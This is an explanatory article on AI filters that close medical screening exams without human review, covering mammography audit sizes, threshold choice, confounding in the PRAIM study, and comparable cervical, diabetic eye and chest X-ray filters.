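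Whether a reviewer judges a cancer "visible" on an earlier exam depends partly on what the reviewer knows. Houssami and Hunter describe a pilot study in which reviewers who knew that cancer was later diagnosed were more likely to call the earlier images positive than reviewers who read the same images in their routine work. A Milan group therefore mixed the screening exams of 130 interval cancers with negative exams and asked three radiologists which patients they would recall. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes a weaker safeguard, in which two radiologists looked at the screening exam before they saw the mammogram taken at diagnosis.

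The total number of interval cancers varies too much by chance to show how many cancers a filter misses. At the Norwegian rate of 1.7 per 1,000, a programme that screens 100,000 women would expect about 170 interval cancers, and that number would typically vary by about 13 by chance. A filter that missed cancers at the rate found in PRAIM's normal-tagged exams would add at most 10. Even MASAI, with more than 100,000 women, couldn't establish whether AI support had changed the rate. A programme would learn more by identifying the interval cancers whose exams the AI had closed and having radiologists review those exams blind.

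Some missed cancers grow so slowly that they are found only at the next screen. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* followed English women for 39 months to include these. Of its 723 cancers, 352 were found at the original screen, 136 were interval cancers and 235 were found at the next round. Screening with AI as the second reader detected 92% of the cancers found at the original screen but only 49% of all 723. Neither figure fairly measures how well anyone read the images, because the 92% excludes every cancer the original screening missed and the 49% counts many that were probably invisible or absent at the time.

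A woman whose cancer appears after follow-up has ended counts as healthy. Studies that biopsy flagged people but only follow up the rest therefore tend to overestimate both sensitivity and specificity, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. This also makes AI products hard to compare. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* found that results for the same AI threshold varied between studies, partly because some looked for missed cancers more thoroughly than others.

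### Reading every case both ways

A paired design gives an answer sooner because every exam goes through both the old process and the new one. In AITIC, the exams that the AI closed still went through ordinary double reading, so the researchers could count the cancers that double reading found but the filter would have missed.

The design still can't be used to find cancers that both processes missed, but it can be used to compare their sensitivities without knowing how many there were. AITIC's strategies found 228 and 198 cancers, or 252 different cancers between them. If those were all the cancers, the sensitivities were 90% and 79%. If both strategies missed another 50, the sensitivities were 75% and 66%. The ratio is 1.15 either way, because both sensitivities have the same denominator.

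That protection covers counts at a fixed threshold. To compare two tests across all thresholds, by AUC, researchers also need to know the status of the people both tests cleared, some of whom never develop symptoms during follow-up. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* uses a mathematical model to show that this can lead researchers to pick the wrong test.

Paired reading also saves no work, since people still read every case. It suits a trial before a filter goes live, but that trial doesn't measure the filter's accuracy two years later, when the software or the X-ray machines have changed.

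### Auditing a sample

A permanent filter needs a check that takes less work, and the obvious choice is to have radiologists read a random sample of the closed exams. Because the exams are selected at random, this audit satisfies the assumption behind Begg and Greenes's correction.

Suppose a programme wants to be confident that its filter closes fewer than 0.5 detectable cancers per 1,000 exams. With PRAIM's mix of exams, that limit would mean losing between 4% and 5% of detectable cancers. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding no cancer in n audited exams would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

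n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0005, n is 5,990. So if radiologists read about 6,000 closed exams and find no cancer, the programme can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5 per 1,000. (A handy approximation is that the upper limit after finding nothing is 3/n.)

A large programme can manage this audit. At PRAIM's average of 39 seconds per normal-tagged exam, one reader would need 65 hours. But a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would close only about 5,700 exams at PRAIM's rate, so it would have to audit more than a year's worth and would save no reading during that time. Small sites would have to pool their audits.

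Even a good filter will often fail this test. PRAIM's radiologists found 0.17 cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged exams, about a third of the limit. At that rate, 6,000 exams contain one cancer on average, and the chance of finding none is only about 36%. If reviewers find one cancer, the required sample rises to about 9,500 exams. For roughly a four-in-five chance of passing, the programme would have to plan for about 18,000 exams and allow up to four cancers.

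Auditing also does some harm. In PRAIM's control group, radiologists recalled 10.8 women per 1,000 exams tagged normal, so auditing 6,000 such exams might mean recalling 65 women, nearly all of them healthy.

### When the auditors miss cancers too

The calculation so far assumes that an auditor finds every cancer a programme would want to count. If she finds only a share s of them, a clean audit needs n/s exams. At the average German radiologist's sensitivity of 87%, that means about 6,900 exams instead of 5,990. Her sensitivity could be lower, because cancers with low AI scores are often harder to see and she may be less alert when she knows she is reading the low-risk pile. If it fell to 41%, as calculated earlier for a reader who adjusts fully to such a list, the audit would need about 14,600 exams.

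Programmes can reduce this problem by mixing audit exams into ordinary lists without marking them. They can also estimate s by adding old exams with a known cancer and a low AI score, and counting how many of those cancers the auditors catch.

Auditors can't find cancers that people can't see in the images, however large the sample. This hardly matters for judging the filter, because human readers would have missed those cancers anyway. But it does matter if the programme reports the result as the sensitivity of screening as a whole, which should account for cancers that both the AI and people miss.

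### What simulations leave out

Eleven of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed were simulations on past exams. Researchers run the AI on old images, apply a rule for combining its scores with the recorded human decisions, and count the cancers. Simulations are quick and safe, and they cover far more women than most trials. But the new workflow involves decisions that nobody made at the time, so the researchers have to invent them.

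When the AI flags a mammogram that the original readers cleared, there are no further tests to show whether it was right. The Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* acknowledges this problem and adds that women whom radiologists recalled were more likely to be diagnosed with cancer, which favours the radiologists in the comparison. It partly corrected for this by counting cancers found at the next screen and later.

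Giving the AI credit for later cancers can instead overstate its accuracy. In the English reader study, the AI flagged 27% of the exams that preceded an interval cancer, but it marked the right place in only 16%. Human arbitrators then overruled many of the correct flags. With AI as the second reader, at least one reader flagged 32% of the interval cancers before arbitration, but only 9% led to a recall afterwards. A simulation that counted each AI flag as a recall would have predicted a large gain in early detection that didn't occur with real arbitrators.

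GEMINI came closer to an answer by giving exams flagged only by AI a live human review. But de Vries and colleagues got test results only for the women the reviewers recalled. Reviewers did not recall 1,290 of the 1,345 women whose exams had a second look, so the status of those 1,290 still depends on follow-up.

Reusing old human decisions also makes accuracy estimates less reliable. When the AI disagreed with the first reader, several of the simulations used the original arbitrators' decision, or the second reader's opinion if there had been no arbitration. Those people were responding to a human colleague, not to software. Readers might also judge the same images differently a second time. In the English study, 22 readers made new arbitration decisions, and in the arm without AI they dismissed about 26 of the 352 cancers that the original screening had found (calculated from the reported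 rates). Reusing the original decisions would have counted all 352 as detected by the human readers.

Triage adds another problem. Radiologists made the old decisions while reading full lists, and the experiments on prevalence and AI labels suggest that they may judge a filtered queue differently.

### Who used the AI viewer in PRAIM

PRAIM observed radiologists at work, so it did not have to invent their decisions, but some radiologists used the AI viewer for exams tagged normal and their usual software for the rest. They could do this because the worklist showed the tag before they chose a viewer.

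The AI viewer worked less well for suspicious exams. At first it lacked synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four views together. Marks made in one viewer also didn't display properly in another, which made consensus conferences awkward.

Eisemann and colleagues hadn't expected this habit. They learned of it from feedback sessions during the study and had to abandon their original analysis plan. An exam went into the AI group if at least one reading was done in the AI viewer, so the habit raised the share of healthy women in that group and left more of the cancers in the control group. The AI had tagged 59.4% of the AI group's exams as normal, compared with 53.3% of the control group's.

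The table shows how much this affects the result. The first four rows are calculated from the published counts, and in the fourth, both groups have the same share of tagged exams.

| Cancers per 1,000 exams | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 0.13 | 0.23 | −45% |
| Not tagged normal | 15.7 | 12.5 | +25% |
| All exams, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| All exams, same share tagged | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
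| All exams, published estimate | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |

The published estimate also adjusts for differences between radiologists, some of whom used the AI viewer far more than others. Eisemann and colleagues estimated each exam's propensity score, the probability e that a given pair of readers would put an exam with a given tag into the AI group. They then used overlap weighting, which gives each exam in the AI group a weight of 1 − e and each exam in the control group a weight of e.

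Suppose one pair of readers' exams join the AI group 80% of the time when they are tagged normal and 20% of the time when they aren't. Out of 100 tagged exams, the 80 in the AI group each get a weight of 0.2 and the 20 in the control group each get a weight of 0.8, so the weights total 16 in each group. Out of 100 untagged exams, the 20 in the AI group each get a weight of 0.8 and the 80 in the control group each get a weight of 0.2, so the weights again total 16 in each group. After weighting, the two groups have the same mix of tagged and untagged exams from this pair.

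The team tested several methods on simulated data with the same bias and chose this one because it alone gave unbiased results with enough statistical power. The estimate barely changed when they also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round, and it rose to 19.0% when they adjusted for individual readers instead of pairs.

But weighting can balance only what the researchers recorded, and they recorded the AI's verdict as tagged or not tagged. A radiologist who switched viewers because they noticed something odd in an untagged exam would still have moved a likely cancer into the control group. That would make the AI look less useful than it was, but other unrecorded habits could have the opposite effect.

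The weights also make the estimate mainly describe radiologists who switched between the two viewers. If a pair always used the AI viewer, e is 1 and their exams get zero weight. Regular users of the AI viewer may have been better or worse at working with the AI than those who switched.

Eisemann and colleagues find the placebo test mentioned earlier reassuring. It gave an average effect of only 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%. Their conclusion that no confounding remains is too strong, because such a test can show that the method handles the switching the researchers knew about but can't detect switching for reasons missing from the data.

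### Late and missing labels in fraud and security

Customers dispute payments they don't recognise, which gives fraud teams a rough equivalent of interval cancers. The disputes can take weeks or months to arrive, so last month's approved payments appear to contain less fraud than they do. If only half of the eventual disputes have come in, the measured miss rate is half what it will be once the rest arrive. Some customers never notice the fraud, so their payments stay recorded as legitimate.

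Unless the customer complains, a bank's team may not learn that it blocked a legitimate payment, because a blocked payment can't lead to a dispute. To measure these false alarms, the bank would have to let a random sample of suspicious payments through and accept some losses.

Security teams have even less evidence of missed cases, since an intruder whose alert the software closed has every reason to stay hidden, and no registry will record the break-in later. Random audits work in principle, but they can require enormous samples because attacks can be so rare. To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 closed alerts is a real attack, analysts would have to review about 300,000 of them and find no attacks. Staging attacks and counting how many alerts the filter closes takes less work, but it measures only the kinds of attack the team thought to stage. Attackers also change their methods in response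 to defences, so a miss rate measured on last year's cases may not hold for this year's.

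## Where should the score threshold for human review be set?

A programme should leave an exam unread when the burden of reading it outweighs the harm reading it could be expected to prevent. Every published threshold relies on a guess about at least one part of this comparison, usually how radiologists will read the remaining exams. The threshold studies all show that each additional slice of exams a filter closes without human review contains more cancers than the slice before it. A filter that performs well on average may therefore be closing some exams that someone should read.

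### The rule for one exam

Take all the exams with a particular AI score. Let p be the share with cancer, d the chance that human reading would find such a cancer, and q the chance that it would lead to the recall of a healthy woman. Let H be the harm of missing a cancer, F the harm of a false alarm and c the cost of the reading itself. A person should read the exam if

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × q × F

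The left side is the expected harm of leaving the exam unread. It includes d because leaving an exam unread does no extra harm if the readers would have missed the cancer anyway. As the AI score rises, p rises much faster than the other terms, so the two sides are normally equal at a single score, which is the threshold.

In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer in every 5,800 exams tagged normal. Reading 5,800 exams twice, at 39 seconds per reading, takes about 126 hours, and led to the recall of about 67 healthy women. Closing these exams unread is justified if avoiding 126 hours of reading and 67 false alarms outweighs detecting one cancer.

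### The rule for a fixed number of hours

Many programmes can't buy more reading time at any price, because there are no radiologists to hire. In that case c is no longer a wage but the value of whatever else the radiologist could have read. If an exam takes t minutes, the programme should rank exams by

(p × d × H − (1 − p) × q × F) / t

and have people read from the top of the list until the hours run out.

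Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women a year with PRAIM's mix of exams and reading times. Double reading all the exams would take about 284 hours, but the hospital has only 200. The 4,326 exams not tagged normal take 161 hours, and the remaining 39 hours are enough to double-read the 1,800 highest-scoring exams that were tagged normal. The other 3,870 or so go unread.

A threshold set this way moves with staffing. If a radiologist leaves, the threshold rises, and women with the same AI score get less scrutiny than they would have a month earlier. To avoid this, a programme needs a ceiling on the threshold, taken from the first rule, and a plan for postponing screening when it doesn't have enough radiologist hours to stay below that ceiling.

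### What each further step costs

The trade-off can worsen quickly as the threshold rises. In an early study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019) ran Transpara on 2,652 exams and calculated what each possible threshold would exclude from human review. Excluding exams that scored 1 or 2 would have removed 17% of exams and 1% of cancers, while excluding those that scored 1 to 5 would have removed 47% of exams and 7% of cancers. The table applies those percentages to 1,000 exams that contain 6 cancers.

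| Exams closed | Number | Cancers among them | Exams closed per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1–2 | 170 | 0.06 | about 2,800 |
| Scores 3–5 | 300 | 0.36 | about 830 |
| Scores 1–5 together | 470 | 0.42 | about 1,100 |

Suppose a single-reading programme will accept one excluded cancer only if it saves at least 1,000 readings. Judged by its average, the higher threshold passes. But a programme that already closes scores of 1 and 2 is deciding only whether to add scores 3 to 5, and those save just 830 readings per cancer. The average looks acceptable because the cheap savings at the bottom of the scale subsidise the expensive ones. (With double reading, all the figures double.)

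These numbers are rough. Nine of the 653 cancers scored 1 or 2, which is about 1.4% rather than 1%, and using the unrounded share lowers the first figure to about 2,100. The exams came from nine earlier reader studies that deliberately included a high proportion of cancers, and only about half were from screening. Doctors had found some of the cancers by touch or ultrasound, so Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues think their percentages may overstate how many screen-detected cancers a filter would exclude. They show one of the nine low-scoring cancers as an example, and none of the six radiologists who read that exam had recalled the woman.

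A Swedish simulation with Lunit's software found an even sharper rise in missed cancers. Ridley's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* reports that closing the exams with the lowest 60% of scores missed none of the screen-detected cancers, closing 70% missed 0.3%, and closing 80% missed 2.6%. At 6 cancers per 1,000 exams, going from 60% to 70% closes about 5,600 exams for each additional cancer missed, while going from 70% to 80% closes only about 720. The average for the whole 80% is still 5,100, so it doesn't show how poor the last step is.

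The most detailed figures come from *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, which applied an open-source model called Mirai to 114,229 American mammograms. It gives results for every threshold, so readers can calculate the downside of each small change in the threshold. The table counts only cancers that a radiologist had recalled at screening.

| Share of exams closed | Cancers lost in this step | Exams closed per cancer lost | False alarms avoided per cancer lost |
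|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | 2 | about 5,600 | about 300 |
| 10% to 36% | 28 | 1,070 | 66 |
| 36% to 56% | 45 | 510 | 37 |
| 56% to 75% | 66 | 320 | 26 |
| 75% to 84% | 64 | 170 | 16 |

The 75% row uses the threshold given by Youden's J, a popular statistical rule that picks the score with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The paper calls this threshold "mathematically optimal". Adding the two measures gives equal weight to 1% of the cancers and 1% of the healthy women, and this dataset had 131 healthy women for every cancer. Under this rule, excluding one more cancer from human review is therefore acceptable if it also removes at least 131 healthy women from the queue. That ratio comes from how common cancer was in the dataset, not from a judgement about how much a missed cancer matters.

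### Putting a price on a missed cancer

Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, make the price explicit. In a simulation that keeps the old human decisions, closing exams can only lower sensitivity or leave it unchanged, and can only raise specificity or leave it unchanged. The two measures can't settle whether the filter is an improvement. If finding a cancer is worth U times as much as avoiding a false alarm, a programme can instead compare thresholds by

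detection rate − recall rate / (1 + U)

and choose the one with the highest result. The formula needs no information about women who weren't recalled, which suits screening data.

Fan and colleagues use a U of 162 for American screening. An earlier analysis inferred that value from radiologists' behaviour, assuming that experienced readers already strike the best balance. It therefore reflects what radiologists do, which may differ from what women would want. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* objects that such values are hard to define and may be hard to justify ethically. That is true, but any threshold a programme picks implies a value, even if the programme doesn't state one.

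Applied to the Mirai table, a value of 162 supports only the smallest filter, which avoids 300 false alarms per lost cancer, though that figure is based on just two cancers. The case for the filter in an earlier American simulation, which closed 19% of exams, is less clear. By the counts in Sossavi and colleagues, it lost one of 173 cancers and avoided 190 recalls. Fan's group could not conclude that it was a significant improvement. They also reanalysed the Norwegian scenarios that close 30%, 50% and 70% of exams, and found that expected utility fell as the AI closed more. From the published rates, the successive steps avoid about 60, 25 and 18 recalls per lost cancer. Fan's group warn that 162 doesn't apply in Europe, where radiologists recall fewer women and usually read in pairs.

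Their formula leaves out reading time, which is the main reason for having a filter. Raising the share of exams the filter closes from 10% to 36% avoids 66 false alarms, 96 short of the 162 needed, but it also saves 1,070 readings. Closing those extra exams therefore makes sense only if about 11 saved readings are worth as much as one avoided false alarm. That is hard to accept if a reading takes a minute and a recall takes an hour of a radiologist's time, as the Norwegian workload study assumed. PRAIM's tagged exams do much better, saving about 120 readings, or 80 minutes, for each false alarm in the shortfall. That would be close to break-even if the American value applied in Germany.

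Health economists measure the health effects of this choice in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* compares several ways of dividing the reading between AI and humans. In the model, having AI and one human read every exam gains 8.8 QALYs and saves €8,439 in screening costs. If no human reads exams scored 0 to 7, the saving rises to €29,376 but the gain falls to 5.2 QALYs. Removing the human reader from those exams therefore saves about €5,800 for each QALY lost. A health service that pays more than that to gain a QALY elsewhere would do better to keep the reader.

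### Thresholds for dropping only the second reader

The same rule allows a much higher threshold if one radiologist has already cleared the exam, because d is then only the chance that a second reader would find something the first missed. A French simulation tested this on 55,589 mammograms from 42,419 women. Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* that the AI rated 76.6% of exams low risk, so it could remove about the same share of second readings.

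Murphy's account leaves unclear how many cancers the AI filter would miss. It describes the AI as the first reader and attributes 183 additional recalls to it, which led to 12 cancer diagnoses, one of them in the low-risk group. But in the trial registration, which Syfrah's *NCT06479772* reproduces, a radiologist has already called every exam normal or benign, and the AI decides which of them can skip the second reading. The 12 cancers are probably the ones that second readers added. If so, the AI would have saved about 42,600 second readings and missed one cancer, a far better rate than any filter in the previous tables, though one cancer is weak evidence for that estimate. According to MedPath, the researchers used exams from 2015 to 2019 at six centres to allow two years of follow-up, but Murphy does not report how many interval cancers there were. French researchers have also registered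 a prospective trial, listed by Syfrah, in which exams below a set AI score get no second radiologist.

Screening programmes that use AI to decide whether an exam needs one reader or two have set different score thresholds. The Capital Region of Denmark has used AI this way in routine screening since November 2021. About 70% of exams there get a single reader, and radiologists' reading workload has fallen by 33.5%, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. ESR's *Research Presentation Session* describes the AIMS Norway trial, which uses a later version of MASAI's software but assigns a single reader only to exams scoring 1 to 7, rather than MASAI's 1 to 9.

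### How researchers have chosen thresholds

Sossavi and colleagues sorted the 13 studies in their review by where the threshold came from.

| Source of the threshold | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's default | 3 | MASAI double-read only the top score |
| Fixed in advance on outside data | 4 | ScreenTrustCAD |
| Fixed on the study's own validation data | 1 | Leibig's deferral simulation |
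| Set to reach a target | 2 | The American filter that closed 19% of exams |
| Tuned afterwards on the test data | 1 | A Turkish simulation that used Youden's J |
| No threshold, only marks and scores | 2 | AI support in Córdoba |

Choosing the threshold on the test data is the weakest method, since a threshold usually performs better on the exams that researchers used to choose it than on new ones. A vendor's default avoids that problem but may not suit the local population. In MASAI, for example, the top score covered fewer exams than intended. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* suggests that thresholds may need to vary with women's age and breast density, the local cancer rate, the X-ray equipment and the radiologists' experience.

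Setting the threshold to meet a target is the most sensible starting point, but it affects how to read the results. Sossavi's group found that triage studies agreed closely on cancer detection, and explained that each study had calibrated its threshold to preserve the programme's past sensitivity. The agreement therefore comes partly from the calibration. It shows that researchers can find a threshold that keeps detection steady in old data, but not that detection will stay steady once the filter is in use.

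### When the readers change

These simulations all assume that radiologists judge the remaining exams as they did before, which Fan's group call "consistent behavior". Recalls rose in AITIC, which showed that this assumption can fail.

Readers might become more willing to recall women as cancer becomes more common in their queue. A threshold tuned on readings from before the filter would then be wrong, and nobody can predict whether it would be too high or too low. If readers find more of the cancers in the remaining queue, the programme can close more exams without human review. If they also raise more false alarms, part of the saving disappears. Rodriguez-Ruiz's group suggest lowering the recall threshold for the remaining exams to make up for the cancers the filter excludes.

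The Mirai study calculates the largest share of exams that a filter could close with no net loss of detected cancers, assuming that radiologists find some of the cancers in the remaining queue that they previously missed. If they find 10% of those cancers, the filter can close about 21% of exams. The figure is 36% if they find 30%, and 53% if they find 70%. The paper states that these detection rates are hypothetical. It doesn't model readers getting worse, but its counts can be used to estimate the effect. With 36% of exams closed, the filter loses 30 cancers. If readers also missed 5% of the cancers they used to find in the remaining queue, they would lose another 34.

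A pilot can replace these guesses with measurements. The programme could start with a low threshold and randomly assign reading lists to that threshold or a slightly higher one. Exams that score above both thresholds would appear in both kinds of list, so any difference in how radiologists judge them would come from the other exams in the list. For exams between the two thresholds, the programme would record the cancers found, false alarms and minutes spent, and use those figures in the rule. It would also audit a random sample of the closed exams to check those below both thresholds. If the rule favours the higher threshold, the programme could adopt it and test a slightly higher one in the same way, because each increase changes the mix of exams that radiologists read.

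Chance limits how precisely a pilot can guide the choice of threshold. In the Mirai data, the exams between the 36% and 56% marks contained about 2 detected cancers per 1,000. A pilot with 10,000 such exams would find 20 on average but could easily find 12 or 29, so its estimate could range from about 340 to 830 exams per cancer. Detecting a 5% fall in readers' sensitivity would take about 1,200 cancers in each group, or some 400,000 exams in all. The Mirai study proposes a laboratory experiment instead, in which radiologists read the same cases without AI and then at several thresholds. Adding extra cancers would greatly reduce the number of exams needed, but would also change how the radiologists read.

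### Rules on unread exams

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as printed in July 2026, don't say whether a programme may leave exams without any human reader. They suggest using AI to support double reading and suggest against replacing it with a single reader supported by AI, but both recommendations are conditional and based on very low-certainty evidence. New Italian guidelines let AI select exams for single or double reading, which Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* describes as a first in Europe. In Germany, an expert named Katalinic told AuntMinnieEurope that PRAIM and MASAI justify giving up human double reading when AI is used.

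Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of automation bias, and being able to override or stop them. It doesn't say that a person must look at every case. The Norwegian researchers behind the workload study took the Act to mean that humans must oversee AI decisions in health care, and treated replacing one of two readers with AI as the most radical change now possible. They add that "overseen" still needs to be defined, and that its meaning might one day allow AI alone to read low-risk exams. The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

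Product approvals are a more immediate barrier, since Transpara's don't cover leaving exams unread. The Mirai study, by a US team, expects that policy and regulation will have to change significantly before hospitals can use such filters. It suggests that regulators could require a local reader study first, then allow a hospital to close only as many exams as it can without a net increase in missed cancers.

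## What do other medical filters show?

Other branches of medicine have let software clear cases without human review for longer than breast screening has. In studies of cervical slides, photographs of diabetic eyes and chest X-rays, the software cleared roughly 20% to 40% of cases and missed few serious ones. Hardly any of these studies measured whether filtering changed how people judged the remaining cases. The clearest warning comes from a cervical screening trial in which readers overlooked abnormal cells that the machine had shown them.

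### Cervical slides that nobody reads

In cervical screening, a nurse or doctor collects cells from the cervix, and a cytoscreener checks them under a microscope for changes that could become cancer. Becton Dickinson's FocalPoint system scans the slides first and ranks them by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells. It can mark the lowest-ranked slides, up to a quarter of the total, as needing "no further review", and the laboratory can then report them as negative without anyone looking at them. On each remaining slide, it directs the cytoscreener to 10 small areas. If any of these looks abnormal, the cytoscreener reads the whole slide. A rival machine, Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System, selects 22 areas on every slide and doesn't exempt any slide from human review.

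In *MAVARIC*, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) tested both machines on slides from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester. They randomly assigned a third of the slides to manual reading only and the rest to both manual and machine-assisted reading. When the two readings disagreed, the worse result decided the woman's care, so manual reading could still catch what assisted reading missed. The main outcome was detection of CIN2 or worse, meaning cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat.

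Cytoscreeners read 60% to 80% more slides a day with the machines, but assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading (relative sensitivity 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.95). In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the abnormal cells to the cytoscreener, who didn't recognise them. The trial doesn't show why, but cytoscreeners may have read too fast or found the cells harder to judge without the rest of the slide. They generally found assisted reading more monotonous and preferred manual reading.

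The filter did much better than the assisted reading. FocalPoint marked 22% of slides as needing no further review, and those slides included 3.1% of the detected cases of CIN2 or worse. The share fell below 1% when Kitchener and colleagues counted only routine screening samples. They recommended against assisted reading but thought the filter deserved further consideration as a way to save staff time. A laboratory that checked only the slides the filter had ruled out would have missed the weaker results of assisted reading.

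The 3.1% leaves out disease that manual readers also missed, because women with two negative readings weren't sent for further tests. In an earlier audit, which Kitchener and colleagues summarise, people quickly reviewed 24,503 slides that a forerunner of FocalPoint had cleared and found 31 suspicious enough to refer, about one in 790. But only about half of the women who needed a repeat test had one, so the audit may have missed some disease.

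Many earlier studies reported that assisted reading found more abnormalities than manual reading. Several compared new slides with samples prepared an older way, or one period with another, and many had no biopsy results. MAVARIC compared two readings of the same slides and checked the abnormal ones by biopsy, so its result deserves more weight.

### When a test changes what cytologists see

Cytologists also miss more when abnormal cells are rare. In an experiment in Boston and South Wales, they judged sets of cell photographs. Half the images were abnormal in some sets, and only 2% or 5% were in others. The Boston group missed 17% of the abnormal images when they were common and 30% when they were rare. The Welsh group, who saw different images, missed 27% and 42%.

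FocalPoint's filter changes prevalence far less than that. If it removes 22% of slides and 3.1% of cases of CIN2 or worse, such cases become about 1.24 times as common in the remaining queue, rising from about 15 to 18 per 1,000 slides at the trial's average rate. The experiment gives no evidence that cytologists would notice this change.

A laboratory test has since changed cytologists' caseload much more than the machines did. All four UK programmes now test samples first for the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers, and cytologists mainly read the positive ones. *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from the IBMS, the professional body for British laboratory scientists, reports a modelled figure of 479,125 slides a year for the English programme. In 2008–09, England screened 3.6 million women. If the HPV test misses almost no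 disease, abnormal slides could become up to about 7.5 times as common among those cytologists read, although vaccination is reducing the amount of disease. Cytologists also know that the samples are HPV-positive, which should make them more willing to flag a slide as abnormal.

The same model estimates that Hologic's newer AI system would cut the time staff spend on each slide from 12.9 minutes to 4.0. It assumes that people using the system are as accurate as people using a microscope, an assumption that did not hold in MAVARIC. Software has changed a great deal since MAVARIC. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women, found higher sensitivity with AI than with manual reading. Cytologists also agreed with more than 99% of the AI's normal classifications, though they could have missed the same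 abnormal cells as the AI.

The IBMS, which produced an earlier paper on the subject with Hologic, wants the NHS to introduce such systems under controlled evaluation, with staff still responsible for the results. Scotland has approved digital cytology in principle, provided a validation study shows it is no worse than current practice.

### Photographs of diabetic eyes

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina (retinopathy), and screening programmes photograph patients' eyes to find the damage before it affects their sight. In England, a primary grader looks at every set of photographs. A secondary grader looks at those with signs of disease and a random 10% of those without, and a third grader settles disagreements.

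Scotland has used software for the first grading of diabetic eye screening photographs since 2011, according to *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025). The system, iGradingM, clears photographs in which it finds no retinopathy and sends the rest, including any it can't grade, through up to three levels of human graders. Portugal also uses software for first grading.

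*Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* tested the Scottish software on 8,271 people in South London. The table shows the software's results when it checked only for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of retinopathy. "Referable" disease is serious enough to need closer monitoring or a hospital visit.

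| Photographs the software used | People cleared | Referable disease missed | People cleared per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two per eye | 2,459 (30%) | 4 of 587 | 615 |
| One per eye | 3,147 (38%) | 9 of 587 | 350 |

Using one photograph clears another 688 people but misses 5 more cases, which is about 138 people cleared per additional miss. As with mammography thresholds, this marginal ratio is much worse than the average. But the software missed none of the 192 people with the more advanced stages of retinopathy, so the missed cases were presumably disease of the macula, the central part of the retina. With only 192 such people, the true miss rate for those stages could still be as high as 2%.

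Newer products vary widely in accuracy. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) relies mainly on an evaluation of 202,886 consecutive screening visits in north-east London. Three products found referable disease about as well as human graders, including across ages and ethnic groups, while five did worse. This comparison slightly favoured the human graders, because their decisions helped set the reference standard. Ophthalmology Breaking News' *First-of-Its-Kind Platform Evaluates AI Fairness and Accuracy in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening* reports accuracy of 95.8% to 99.5% for the most advanced disease. If "accuracy" here means sensitivity, the weakest product missed about eight times as many of these patients as the strongest.

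The three good products all raised more false alarms than human graders. This matters for the next reviewer because the software can increase or decrease the share of her cases that have disease, depending on at which stage the programme uses it.

Suppose 10,000 people attend screening, 3,400 of them with retinopathy (roughly the British rate), and the software clears 3,500 healthy people and nobody with the disease. If it filters cases before the primary graders, who still check a tenth of the cleared cases, the share of their cases with retinopathy rises from 34% to about 50%. If it replaces the primary graders, the secondary graders get that same queue. The primary graders were better than the software at recognising healthy eyes, so theyّ passed on fewer healthy cases. If they made no mistakes, the share of the secondary graders' cases with retinopathy falls from 84% to about 50%.

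The experiments on prevalence suggest that primary graders would then become more willing to report disease, and secondary graders less willing. Macdonald and colleagues suggest that graders who see the software's result might also anchor on it and let more of its false alarms through, and that hiding the result might leave their accuracy unaffected. But hiding it wouldn't prevent a shift caused by the mix of cases.

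Nobody has good data on which of these happens. The UK National Screening Committee's review found little evidence on how secondary graders respond to the extra referrals, and no study of the proposed English arrangement as a whole. It concludes that the best products are ready for an NHS trial, which should measure how the next grader behaves. In *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the committee says it does not currently recommend automated grading and invites comments on the review until 3 August.

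England's existing 10% check would give such a trial an unusually strong audit. The programme screened just over a million people in 2020–21. If software cleared 35% of them, graders would re-examine 10% of the cleared cases, or about 35,000 a year. That is nearly six times the 6,000 exams in the mammography audit worked out earlier. The review suggests checking more than 10% at first.

### Chest X-rays reported as normal

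A chest X-ray filter works on a very different queue, because many of the patients are already ill. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British evaluation of 82,761 X-ray reports, of which doctors had judged 37,048 normal. Even a perfect filter could therefore have closed no more than 45% of the cases.

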